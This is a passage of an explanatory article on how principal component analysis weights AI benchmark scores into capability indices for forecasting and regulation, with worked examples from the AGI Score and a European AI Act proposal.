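# Weighting AI capability scores with principal component analysis in aggregate forecasts

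## Why an aggregate AI forecast needs weights

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for condensing many related measurements into a few numbers. Some AI forecasters use it to combine a model's scores on several capabilities, such as coding, reading and mathematics, into a single index. They multiply each score by a weight, which sets how much that capability counts, and add up the results. Forecasters must choose the weights before they can predict when AI as a whole will reach some level, because the same scores can give quite different dates under different weights.

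*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It scores a model on ten dimensions, each worth up to 10 points, and calls the total the AGI Score. This prominent index weights the dimensions equally instead of using PCA. The paper reports scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

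| Dimension (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

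In Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a total above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note he kept both dates and said that the newest models had made him more confident in his forecast. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website.

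### How the date depends on the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every dimension 10% to favour breadth, and they describe their weights as "one of many possible configurations". Their table makes it easy to try others. The last column below comes from a deliberately crude extrapolation, which draws a straight line through the totals for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) and extends it to 95%.

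| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every dimension | 27% | 57% | Second half of 2028 |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics; the other seven share 40% equally | 41% | 74% | Early 2027 |
| 40% for memory storage; the other nine share 60% equally | 18% | 38% | Mid-2032 |

Two points are too few for a forecast, and the first date is probably close to Khoja's by luck. But the two dates are more than five years apart, even though the models are identical in both rows.

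Khoja and Hiscott considered each dimension on which GPT-5 loses points and judged whether closing the gap would take ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, or a shift as large as the one to pretrained transformers, the design behind today's language models. They thought ordinary research and engineering would be enough for nearly all of the gaps. On MindCube, for instance, a test of spatial memory, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. That is still below the average person, but scores are rising fast. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience after training, was the exception. Both scored models got zero on it, and Khoja and Hiscott think progress needs a breakthrough.

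The weights matter to this kind of forecast too. With ten equally weighted dimensions, a model with no long-term memory storage can score at most 90%, so it cannot pass the 95% threshold until it earns at least half the points for memory. If memory storage counted for 4% instead and the other nine dimensions shared the remaining 96%, a model with no such memory could score 96%. On Khoja and Hiscott's account of the obstacles, ordinary engineering alone would then be enough to pass the threshold, whereas passing it under equal weights requires a breakthrough in memory.

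Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total. A forecaster could also avoid weights by requiring every dimension to reach some minimum. The forecast date is then the date when the last dimension reaches its minimum. This rule suits a system that is only as strong as its weakest part, but it ignores progress on the other dimensions, and most people who publish a single figure for AI capability prefer some kind of average.

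### Variance, correlation and the first component

PCA calculates the weights from how the scores of existing models vary, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose them. The forecaster still decides which dimensions to include.

The weighting relies mainly on two ideas from statistics, variance and correlation. Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is. It is the average of the squared distances between each model's score and the mean. If every model scores the same on a test, the variance is zero and the scores give no way to tell the models apart. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It ranges from −1 (a perfect linear relation in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation in which both rise together).

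Take five invented models, A to E, with scores in coding and reading.

| Model | Coding | Reading | Coding, standardised | Reading, standardised | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 62 | −1.41 | −0.88 | −1.62 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.71 | −1.32 | −1.43 |
| C | 50 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 72 | 0.71 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.62 |

The coding scores span 80 points and the reading scores only 12. That difference may only reflect how hard the test-makers made their questions, so the usual practice is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Both columns then have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The plot below shows standardised coding scores on the horizontal axis and standardised reading scores on the vertical axis.

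```
            |   D   /
            |    /  E
            |  /
------------C------------
         /  |
    A  /    |
    /   B   |
```

The points form a tilted cloud because models that are good at coding also tend to be good at reading (the correlation is 0.87). The slanting line runs along the cloud's longest direction. A model's score on the first component, or PC1, is the position along this line where its point lands when projected at a right angle. PC1 is the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most across the models, with the squared weights required to add to one because bigger weights could otherwise raise the variance without limit. Here both weights are 0.71, which gives the index in the last column, and PC1 accounts for 93% of the total variance. The other 7% is variation at right angles to the line, which comes from differences between a model's standardised coding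 and reading scores.

If the forecaster had not standardised the scores, coding would have received a weight of 0.99 and reading 0.14, only because the coding scores were more spread out.

PCA on standardised scores always gives two positively correlated dimensions equal weights, but with three or more the weights can differ. For example, if coding and mathematics have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a correlation of only 0.3 with a hearing test, the weights are 0.65 for coding, 0.65 for mathematics and 0.40 for hearing. PCA gives more weight to dimensions that correlate more strongly with the others, so hearing's lower weight does not reflect how useful it is.

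The AGI Score shows how PCA can ignore an important capability, although two models are far too few for a serious analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have identical scores on memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. Because those three dimensions have no variance, standardising them would mean dividing by zero, so they drop out of the index. The remaining seven get equal weights, so after standardising, the one-point gain in general knowledge counts for as much as the seven-point gain in reasoning. Memory storage, the dimension that Khoja and Hiscott's forecast depends on, gets no weight. PCA bases its weights on differences between existing models, so it gives no weight to a capability that all of them lack, however much that capability may matter to the forecast.

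### Where the method comes from

The statistician Karl Pearson introduced PCA in 1901 to find the line or plane that fits a set of points most closely. When distance is measured at right angles to the line, the closest line is also the one along which the points spread out most, so Pearson's problem has the same answer as the one in the plot above. Harold Hotelling developed the method independently in 1933 and published it in a journal of educational psychology.

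By then, psychologists had been working on a similar question for decades. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed the pattern to a single general factor of intelligence. His work led to factor analysis, a method related to PCA that separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. Hendrycks and colleagues took the AGI Score's dimensions from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists derived from about a century of factor analysis of test results. The dimensions are therefore based on correlations between abilities in people, not in AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues based the 10% weights on a judgement about breadth.

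Economists and social scientists faced the same problem when they tried to sum up a country's condition in one figure. The chapter *Principal Component Analysis*, from an online work on measuring inclusive growth, argues for examining the data first, because an index assembled arbitrarily, with little attention to how its variables relate, may mislead the policymakers who rely on it. The work's analysts standardised their variables, ran PCA and kept every component that explained more than 10% of the variance and more than a single standardised variable would, which gave them several separate indices instead of one. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues brought PCA into AI forecasting in 2024, and a European proposal also uses it to weight AI capability scores.

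### Ranking, thresholds and trends

People use capability indices to rank models, set thresholds and extrapolate trends, and an error in the weights causes different problems for each use.

Small changes in the weights can reverse the ranking of models that score nearly the same. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point above GPT-6.1 Sol. The firm attributes Argon's gains to fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and better performance on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps. An index that gave hallucinations slightly less weight could plausibly put Argon behind both rivals. Argon's 23-point lead over Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would be much harder to overturn.

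A threshold depends on the value of the index itself. Hendrycks and colleagues define a score of 100% as AGI, but PCA provides no such fixed reference point. A PC1 score measures how far a model is from the average of the models in the table, so adding stronger models raises the average and lowers an old model's score, even though the old model has not changed. Anyone who uses a PCA threshold in a forecast or a rule has to keep the set of models, the averages and the weights behind it fixed.

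Extrapolation depends on the shape of the score curve over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models over periods in which any single benchmark would saturate, with the leading models bunched near the top score. It links the index to each benchmark through an S-shaped curve. The index puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162. The last figure has a margin of about three points either way.

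A long series like that also lets forecasters look for changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score to April 2024. It compares this with a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on the Time Horizon benchmark from the evaluator METR, which tracks how long a task AI can complete. Both point to faster progress, but a forecaster who extended the first trend would expect much more progress than one who extended the second.

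Aggregate capability curves matter because a bend in one could be an early sign that AI is speeding up its own development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. A steadily rising capability index could not settle such a question by itself, because any weighted average, with or without PCA weights, can hide an acceleration in one of its parts. If ten dimensions have been improving at the same pace and one of them doubles its pace, an index that gives that dimension 10% of the weight grows only 10% faster, which would be easy to mistake for noise. With half the weight on that dimension, the index would grow 50% faster.

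## Building the table of models and scores

PCA starts from a score table with one row per model and one column per dimension. The forecaster has to decide which models and dimensions to include, which scale to put the scores on, and how to handle gaps and errors. PCA cannot correct a bad decision at this stage, because every number in the table enters the calculation as a real measurement.

### Choosing the dimensions

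The forecast should determine which dimensions the table includes. Someone who wants to know when AI could do most office work needs columns for using software and finishing long tasks, even if good tests of those are scarce. It is easier to collect whatever benchmarks already have scores, but that tilts the index toward abilities with many benchmarks before PCA is run. If a table has six columns for mathematics and coding and one for hearing, an equally weighted index gives hearing only 14% of the weight, and PCA will usually give it less.

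Public scores cover some capabilities much more than others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, most of which test mathematics, coding, agentic tasks or knowledge. They kept one column per family of benchmarks, because scores on two versions of the same test agree for reasons that have little to do with shared capability. A forecaster can go further and average the scores from all tests of one capability into a single column.

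Grouping benchmarks takes judgement. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, including four "economic" ones that imitate paid work. Zhu classed Terminal-Bench Hard as economic in the analysis plan but as scientific coding in the final paper, although its scores move closely with those of the economic benchmarks. Zhu calls the choice contestable.

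In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose criteria for selecting benchmarks, aimed at regulators applying the EU's AI Act. They want benchmarks that are widely accepted, public and either general or testing a skill that the rest of the set lacks. They exclude a benchmark as saturated if the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, and they suggest questioning any that costs more than $1,000 or takes more than three days of one person's work to run. Limiting costs can reduce the range of skills covered. Their worked example omits the two agentic benchmarks from their recommended set of six, and those two are also the most expensive.

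### What counts as one model

Many models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, and a leaderboard may list each setting separately. Zhu's July 2026 copy of the leaderboard has 548 of these configurations. If each one gets its own row, a developer that offers six settings counts six times toward the weights, and the near-copies make the table look more informative than it is.

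Zhu ran a factor analysis both ways. The first factor (the counterpart of PC1) accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share when the settings had separate rows, and 90.2% when each base model had one row. This may be because longer reasoning helps with mathematics more than with recalling facts, which would make two settings of one model differ in a way that two generations of models do not. But the second table has only seven fewer rows than the first (89 instead of 96), so some of the gap of almost 16 points probably comes from an unstable estimate. PC1's share of the total variance, a different measure, was 79.4% with the settings separate.

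There are several ways to reduce a model's scores to one row. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a PCA of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, keeps each model's best score on each benchmark across reasoning settings. *Messier* (2026) applies the same rule to scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. This suits a forecast of the most that AI can do. However, the row can combine scores from different settings that no single setting achieves, and models tested more often have more chances of a lucky high score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead fix one setting per model, usually the one its developer features most prominently. This avoids both problems but can understate what the model can do.

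The forecaster also has to decide which kind of model to include. The main table in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses pretrained models that developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions. Those models suited a study of how capability grows with training compute, but a forecast about the products people use would need the finished versions.

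Testing conditions should match across the table, whatever its rows are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeat runs of the same test can differ by one to three points, and that changing the testing software can change a score by more than five. Artificial Analysis tests every model with the same software, so its leaderboard is a more consistent source than scores collected from developers' announcements.

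### Percentages or logits

Raising a score from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while raising it from 89% to 99% removes ten out of every eleven. Both are gains of ten percentage points, but the second is larger on the logit scale. The logit of a score of *s* percent is ln(*s* / (100 − *s*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

| Change in score | Wrong answers per 100 | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
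|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 50 to 40 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 89% to 99% | 11 to 1 | 10 | 2.50 |

On this scale the second gain is about six times as large as the first. Logits suit PCA because PCA captures straight-line relations, and taking logits straightens the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores tend to follow as models improve, rising slowly near the floor and ceiling and quickly in the middle. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) transforms leaderboard scores this way before fitting a linear statistical model to them.

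Several benchmarks in Zhu's table, including a frontier physics test called CritPt, have most of their scores near the floor. Converting the percentage scores to logits raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

But logits magnify luck when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a test with 200 questions, going from 198 right answers to 199 adds 0.70 logits, while going from 100 to 101 adds 0.02. If some questions have wrong answer keys, the leading models' scores may differ only because of how they happened to answer those questions. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so the forecaster must also choose a cap. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) limits scores to between 0.5% and 99.5%, which makes a perfect score 5.3 logits. A cap of 99.9% would make it 6.9.

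The choice of scale makes little difference when predicting missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them with the same method on different scales. The median error was 4.63 points with logits and 4.66 with each model's rank on the benchmark. Logits, taken before standardising, are a sensible default for percentage scores, particularly when some are close to 0% or 100%. Ratings from head-to-head comparisons have no ceiling and can stay as they are before standardising.

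### Missing scores

Most cells in a public score table are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos first collected scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, which filled 7.6% of the cells. They merged duplicates, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. The resulting table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks is still only 23.3% full.

The simplest way to handle missing scores is to keep only the models that have every score. No scores have to be estimated, but the table shrinks quickly. The largest complete tables that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found had 42 models for four benchmarks, 11 for seven and only 6 for thirteen. Zhu began with 548 configurations, kept the 421 with scores on at least eight of thirteen benchmarks, and ended with the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the main analysis. Zhu had left out the thirteenth, the only one that tests vision,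 because requiring it would have left at most 66 of the 96.

Models with complete scores are also an unusual sample. Zhu's results apply only to the 96 configurations on which Artificial Analysis had run the newer economic tests. Requiring complete scores can also exclude the newest models, which matter most to a forecaster. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiles scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. It reports 42% coverage, although its count of 246 filled cells out of 546 gives 45%. Old models have no scores on tests created later, and developers of new models have stopped reporting the old tests. Only 19 models have scores on all five core benchmarks. The best of these are OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), although the full table includes GPT-5.

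The alternative is to fill the gaps, which is called imputation. Epoch AI used a nearest-neighbour method. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and converted percentages to logits. For each gap, it then found the five models with the most similar scores and averaged their results on the missing benchmark, weighted by similarity. The method is easy to understand and doesn't assume a straight-line relation. But an average cannot exceed the best of the five neighbours' scores, so the method tends to underrate a new model that is ahead of all the others.

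Ruan and colleagues used PCA to fill in missing scores. Suppose model E, one of the five invented models from the introduction, is missing its reading score of 70. The method starts by filling in the other four models' average reading score, 65. It then runs PCA on the standardised table and replaces the 65 with the value that PC1 implies for E, 67.9. It repeats the calculation with each new value until the value stops changing, in this case at 75.2.

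The filled score puts E exactly on the PC1 line. Real scores scatter around that line because every model has its own strengths and every test has some noise, but a score calculated from the other columns doesn't. The correlation between coding and reading therefore rises from 0.87 to 0.94, and PC1's variance share from 93% to 97%. Leaving E out would have given 0.88 and 94%. The pattern is stronger partly because an earlier round of PCA produced the filled score. Nearest-neighbour filling can have a similar effect, since averaging five models removes much of what is particular to each one.

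Studies outside AI have found related effects. *Comparison of Data Imputation Techniques and their Impact* (2008) found that the first component's share was 6% higher in the filled data than in the real data. *Predicting feature imputability in the absence of ground truth* (2020) tested two methods of filling in a dataset and found that their accuracy on each column rose almost exactly in line with that column's correlation with the first component. A dimension that correlates weakly with the first component, such as hearing in a table full of mathematics and coding, is therefore likely to get the worst estimates.

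How much this matters depends on how many cells are empty. Fewer than 1% were empty in Ruan and colleagues' main table. Their 77 models were openly available, so they could run most of the missing tests themselves, and poor guesses in the remaining cells could hardly have changed the result. Krakauer analysed complete blocks, so he didn't fill any cells. If he had filled the whole table, more than half its numbers would have been estimates. Some old and new benchmarks have few or no models in common, so the correlations between them would have come almost entirely from the filling method.

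Filled-in scores can still be quite accurate. The best method Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried for filling every gap had a median error of 4.6 points on published scores they had hidden. Scores that nobody chose to publish may be harder to predict. Even accurate estimates can inflate correlations if they all err towards the shared pattern.

Running the missing tests is the best solution if the models are still available. If they aren't, a forecaster can restore the scatter when filling the gaps. *Multiple imputation for continuous variables using a Bayesian principal component analysis* (2014) does this by treating each value as a signal plus noise. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values, and the spread of the results shows how much depends on the guesses. A forecaster can also test a filling method by deleting scores from a complete block in the same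 pattern as the real gaps, filling them and checking whether the weights change. Baucks, Wiskott and Schmucker (2025), in *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook*, used simulations in a similar way to study the effect of missing university grades. Some indices avoid filling gaps. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one capability number per model directly from the existing scores, but this replaces PCA with a different statistical model.

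### Faulty runs

A wrong score can do more damage than a missing one. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four benchmarks on 33 models to show how a regulator could compute PCA weights. They describe the resulting table of scores as a proof of concept with many known failures.

| Model | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
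| Llama-2-7B | 8.3% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 15.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 39.3% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% |
| Average of all 33 | 57.4% | 39.3% | 44.5% | 72.5% |

DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) before it answered. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are two sizes of the same 2023 model from Meta. The smaller supposedly beat o1-preview on hard mathematics, by 73.3% to 73.0%, while the larger got nothing right. Their science scores are identical and equal the average of the other 31 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few gaps with PCA imputation, and these two science scores look like gaps that the method left at its starting guess.

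A few such rows have a large effect because variance depends on squared distances. A model three standard deviations from the average contributes nine times as much as a model one standard deviation away. These four rows are 12% of the table but account for 47% of its standardised variance, and Llama-2-13B alone accounts for 16%. They also distort the standardising step by raising the standard deviation on MMLU-Pro from 12 points to 20, which shrinks the standardised differences between all the other models by more than 40%.

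Errors in the table can raise or lower PC1's share of the variance. A model that fails every test because of a software fault makes the dimensions look more closely related than they are. QwQ's row, with a high coding score and almost nothing elsewhere, makes them look less related. The second effect is stronger in this table, so removing the four rows raises PC1's share from 69% to about 78%.

Simple checks would have caught most of these errors before any PCA. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, so guessing should score about 10%, and a model that scores well below that has probably failed to give its answers in the required format. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so guessing should score 25%. Comparing scores with these guessing rates flags QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and a fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 10.6% on GPQA Diamond. Comparing models from the same family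 reveals the errors in the two Llama-2 models' mathematics scores.

The forecaster may find subtler errors by removing one model at a time and recomputing PC1. Krakauer did this with the 19 models with complete scores and measured how far the direction of PC1 turned. The average was 1.9 degrees, but removing DeepSeek-V3 turned it by 5.6 degrees, which he attributes to that model's unusual mix of reasoning and knowledge. A large turn is a reason to inspect a model's row and rerun its tests, but deleting the row automatically could discard a real difference between models.

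## Computing the weights, with a European proposal as the worked case

Most statistics software can run PCA on a finished score table with one line of code. A forecaster still needs to know what that line computes, because "weights" can mean several different sets of numbers in software and papers, and mixing them up can produce an index that isn't PC1.

The worked case is a proposal that Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. They propose using PCA weights to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", a legal category in the EU's AI Act that brings extra safety duties. Their example uses the previous section's table of 33 models and four benchmarks, including its faulty rows, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a ranking of the models.

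### The calculation step by step

1. Standardise every column of the score table. Call the result *Z*, with *n* rows (models) and *p* columns (dimensions).
2. Form the correlation matrix *R* = *Z*ᵀ*Z* / *n*. This is a square table with the correlation between every pair of dimensions.
3. Solve *Rv* = λ*v*. Here *v* is a list of *p* numbers, called an eigenvector, and λ is a single number, its eigenvalue. The equation picks out the lists that *R* stretches or shrinks without changing their direction.
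4. Take the eigenvector with the largest λ and scale it so that its squared entries add to one. Its entries are the PC1 weights.
5. Fix the sign, so that a higher index means a more capable model.
6. Compute each model's index by multiplying its standardised scores by the entries and adding up the results.
7. For reporting, divide each entry by the sum of all the entries, so that the weights add to one.

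The equation in step 3 follows from the definition of PC1. For any list of weights *w*, the index *Zw* has variance *w*ᵀ*Rw*. *Statistical hypothesis testing of factor loading in principal component analysis* shows that maximising this variance, when the squared weights must sum to one, gives *Rw* = λ*w*, and that the resulting index has variance λ. PC1 therefore has the largest λ. The *p* standardised dimensions each have a variance of 1, so the total variance is *p* and PC1's share is λ/*p*.

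Hobbhahn and colleagues don't print their correlation matrix, but their published scores give these values:

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | 0.60 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| MATH | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.45 |
| HumanEval | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 1 |

One way to find the eigenvector is to start with a weight of 1 for each of the four benchmarks and update the weights repeatedly. Each update multiplies the correlations in a benchmark's row by the current weights and adds the results to get that benchmark's new weight. The first round therefore adds up each row, which gives about 2.9, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.6. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. After a few more rounds, the weights settle close to the normalised weights that Hobbhahn and colleagues report: 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 for GPQA, 0.251 for MATH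 and 0.233 for HumanEval.

MMLU-Pro gets the largest weight because it correlates fairly well with all three other benchmarks. HumanEval gets the smallest because its correlations with GPQA and MATH are weak. The eigenvalues sum to 4 and the largest is about 2.78, so PC1 accounts for 69% of the variance. The next two components account for 18% and 6%.

The forecaster has to fix the sign because if *v* solves the equation, so does −*v*, and software may return either. With the wrong sign, the best model gets the lowest index. If every correlation is positive, all the entries of the first eigenvector have the same sign, and the forecaster only has to flip them if they are negative. Mixed signs may mean that lower values are better in one column, as with a hallucination rate, in which case the forecaster should reverse that column before running PCA.

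### Four meanings of "weight"

For the European table, the numbers that people call weights look like this:

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector entry | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Loading (entry × √λ) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Squared loading | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Weight per unit of raw score | 2.60 | 3.27 | 2.30 | 1.98 |

The eigenvector entries are the multipliers for standardised scores. Dividing them by their sum gives the normalised weights above.

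A loading is the correlation between a dimension and the component, so it can't exceed 1. Its square is the share of the dimension's variance that the component accounts for. PC1 accounts for 77% of the variance in MMLU-Pro scores and 60% in HumanEval scores.

For unstandardised scores, each benchmark's weight is its eigenvector entry divided by the standard deviation of its scores.

Authors use these names inconsistently. *Statistical hypothesis testing of factor loading in principal component analysis* notes that analysts often use the eigenvector itself as the "factor loading". *On the analysis of clonogenic survival data*, a paper on how cells respond to radiation, calls the entries loadings and the correlations "rescaled loadings". *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* distinguishes between weights, which are used to compute the component from the variables, and loadings,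 which are used to reconstruct the variables from the component. In most cases, readers can tell which numbers a paper reports by summing their squares for one component. The sum is 1 for eigenvector entries and λ for correlations.

Confusing entries with loadings does little harm if the index uses only one component. They differ by the constant factor √λ, so they rank the models identically and give the same normalised weights. Squaring the loadings changes the weights. In the introduction's example, the entries for coding, mathematics and hearing were 0.65, 0.65 and 0.40. Dividing by their sum gives hearing 23% of the weight, while squaring them first gives it 16%. Both sets of weights add to one, and either could appear in a paper as "PCA weights", but only the 23% version reproduces PC1.

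### GPT-4o by hand

Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o to set their threshold. The table below shows GPT-4o's scores at the standardising and weighting steps.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Average | Standard deviation (points) | Standardised | Entry | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 57.4% | 20.3 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GPQA | 43.9% | 39.3% | 15.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
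| MATH | 47.6% | 44.5% | 21.8 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 72.5% | 23.5 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| **Index** | | | | | | **0.99** |

Hobbhahn and colleagues simplify this for companies that want to score a new model. The averages, standard deviations and entries stay fixed, so they can be merged into one formula, with scores written as fractions (73.5% is 0.735):

Index = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

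For GPT-4o, the four products are 1.91, 1.44, 1.09 and 1.79. They add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. The published value is 0.993, and the gap comes from rounding the coefficients.

GPQA has the largest coefficient, despite an ordinary normalised weight of 0.251, because its scores are the least spread out. Each coefficient is the benchmark's entry divided by its standard deviation, which gives about 3.3 for GPQA (0.50 / 0.153) and 2.0 for HumanEval (0.47 / 0.235). Ten more points on GPQA therefore raise a model's index by 0.33, compared with 0.20 for ten more on HumanEval.

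These coefficients depend heavily on which models are in the table. Removing the four faulty rows described in the previous section would raise MMLU-Pro's coefficient from 2.60 to about 4.5, well above GPQA's, but would change no normalised weight by more than about half a percentage point. Publishing only the normalised weights hides this sensitivity and omits the averages and standard deviations needed to reproduce the index.

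The index also has a maximum of 4.90, the value for a model with perfect scores on all four benchmarks, so no trend in it can continue past that value. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the table, was already at 3.11.

### Standardised and unstandardised PCA

PCA on the raw scores uses the covariance matrix instead of the correlation matrix, and so keeps each dimension's original spread. *Seven confluence principles* gives the example of doubling every value of one variable, which changes the result of unstandardised PCA but not of standardised PCA.

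The four European benchmarks differ less in spread than coding and reading did in the introduction's example, so the effect is milder. The two methods have to be compared in the same units, because standardised PCA produces weights for standardised scores and unstandardised PCA produces weights for raw ones. Here are both as weights per point of raw score, rescaled to sum to one:

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval |
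|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised PCA | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Unstandardised PCA | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Without standardising, GPQA goes from the largest weight to the smallest, and HumanEval does the reverse. A point on GPQA is worth about 1.7 points on HumanEval with standardising and less than 0.6 without it. PC1's variance share barely changes (70% instead of 69%), so a forecaster can't use it to choose between the methods. The same eight models in this table also score above the GPT-4o threshold with either method.

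Standardising the scores before PCA is the safer default. Unstandardised PCA makes sense when the dimensions share a unit and a wider spread means larger differences in capability, but benchmark scores rarely meet the second condition. For example, HumanEval's large spread comes partly from a few models that scored close to zero, at least some of them because of faulty runs, and unstandardised PCA gives the benchmark more weight as a result.

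### Combining several components

PC1 leaves out whatever the other components capture. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the JRC, describes a variant that uses several components. The analyst keeps the largest components and rotates them, turning the axes so that each dimension loads mainly on one component. The analyst then assigns each dimension to a component, weights it within that component's group by its squared loading, and weights each group by its component's share of the variance that the retained components explain.

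The handbook's example is an index of technological achievement with eight indicators for 23 countries. Four components explain 87% of the variance. University enrolment is nearly the only indicator that loads heavily on one of them, so it gets 16% of the total weight, whereas PC1 alone would tend to give it little. For AI, the variant could keep a substantial weight on a dimension such as hearing in a table dominated by coding and mathematics.

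But it also involves more choices, such as how to extract the components. When the OECD's analysts used maximum likelihood, another standard technique, university enrolment's weight fell from 16% to 2%. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a dimension that moves against its group would still get a positive weight. The result is no longer the weighted sum with the most variance, so a forecaster who uses this variant should not call it PC1.

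The handbook warns that weights from PCA or factor analysis correct for overlapping information and do not measure an indicator's theoretical importance. It adds that the method can't estimate weights if the indicators are uncorrelated. In that case, every eigenvalue is 1, so every direction has the same variance and PCA has no basis for choosing one.

### The threshold, the tests and the updates

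A regulator needs a threshold to sort models into legal categories by their index. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator choose a reference model it considers borderline and use that model's index as the threshold. For illustration, they chose GPT-4o, as of February 2025, which sets the threshold at 0.99. They call that choice arbitrary and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. The choice of reference model matters far more than small differences in the weights. Eight models in the table score above GPT-4o, but only o3-mini scores above o1-preview.

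PCA ranks the models, but the regulator uses legal and policy grounds to choose the reference model that sets the threshold. A forecaster predicting when AI will reach some level on a PCA index also has to choose a threshold, and can make it easier to understand by tying it to a known model.

To save money, the proposal tests models in stages. The percentages are only illustrative.

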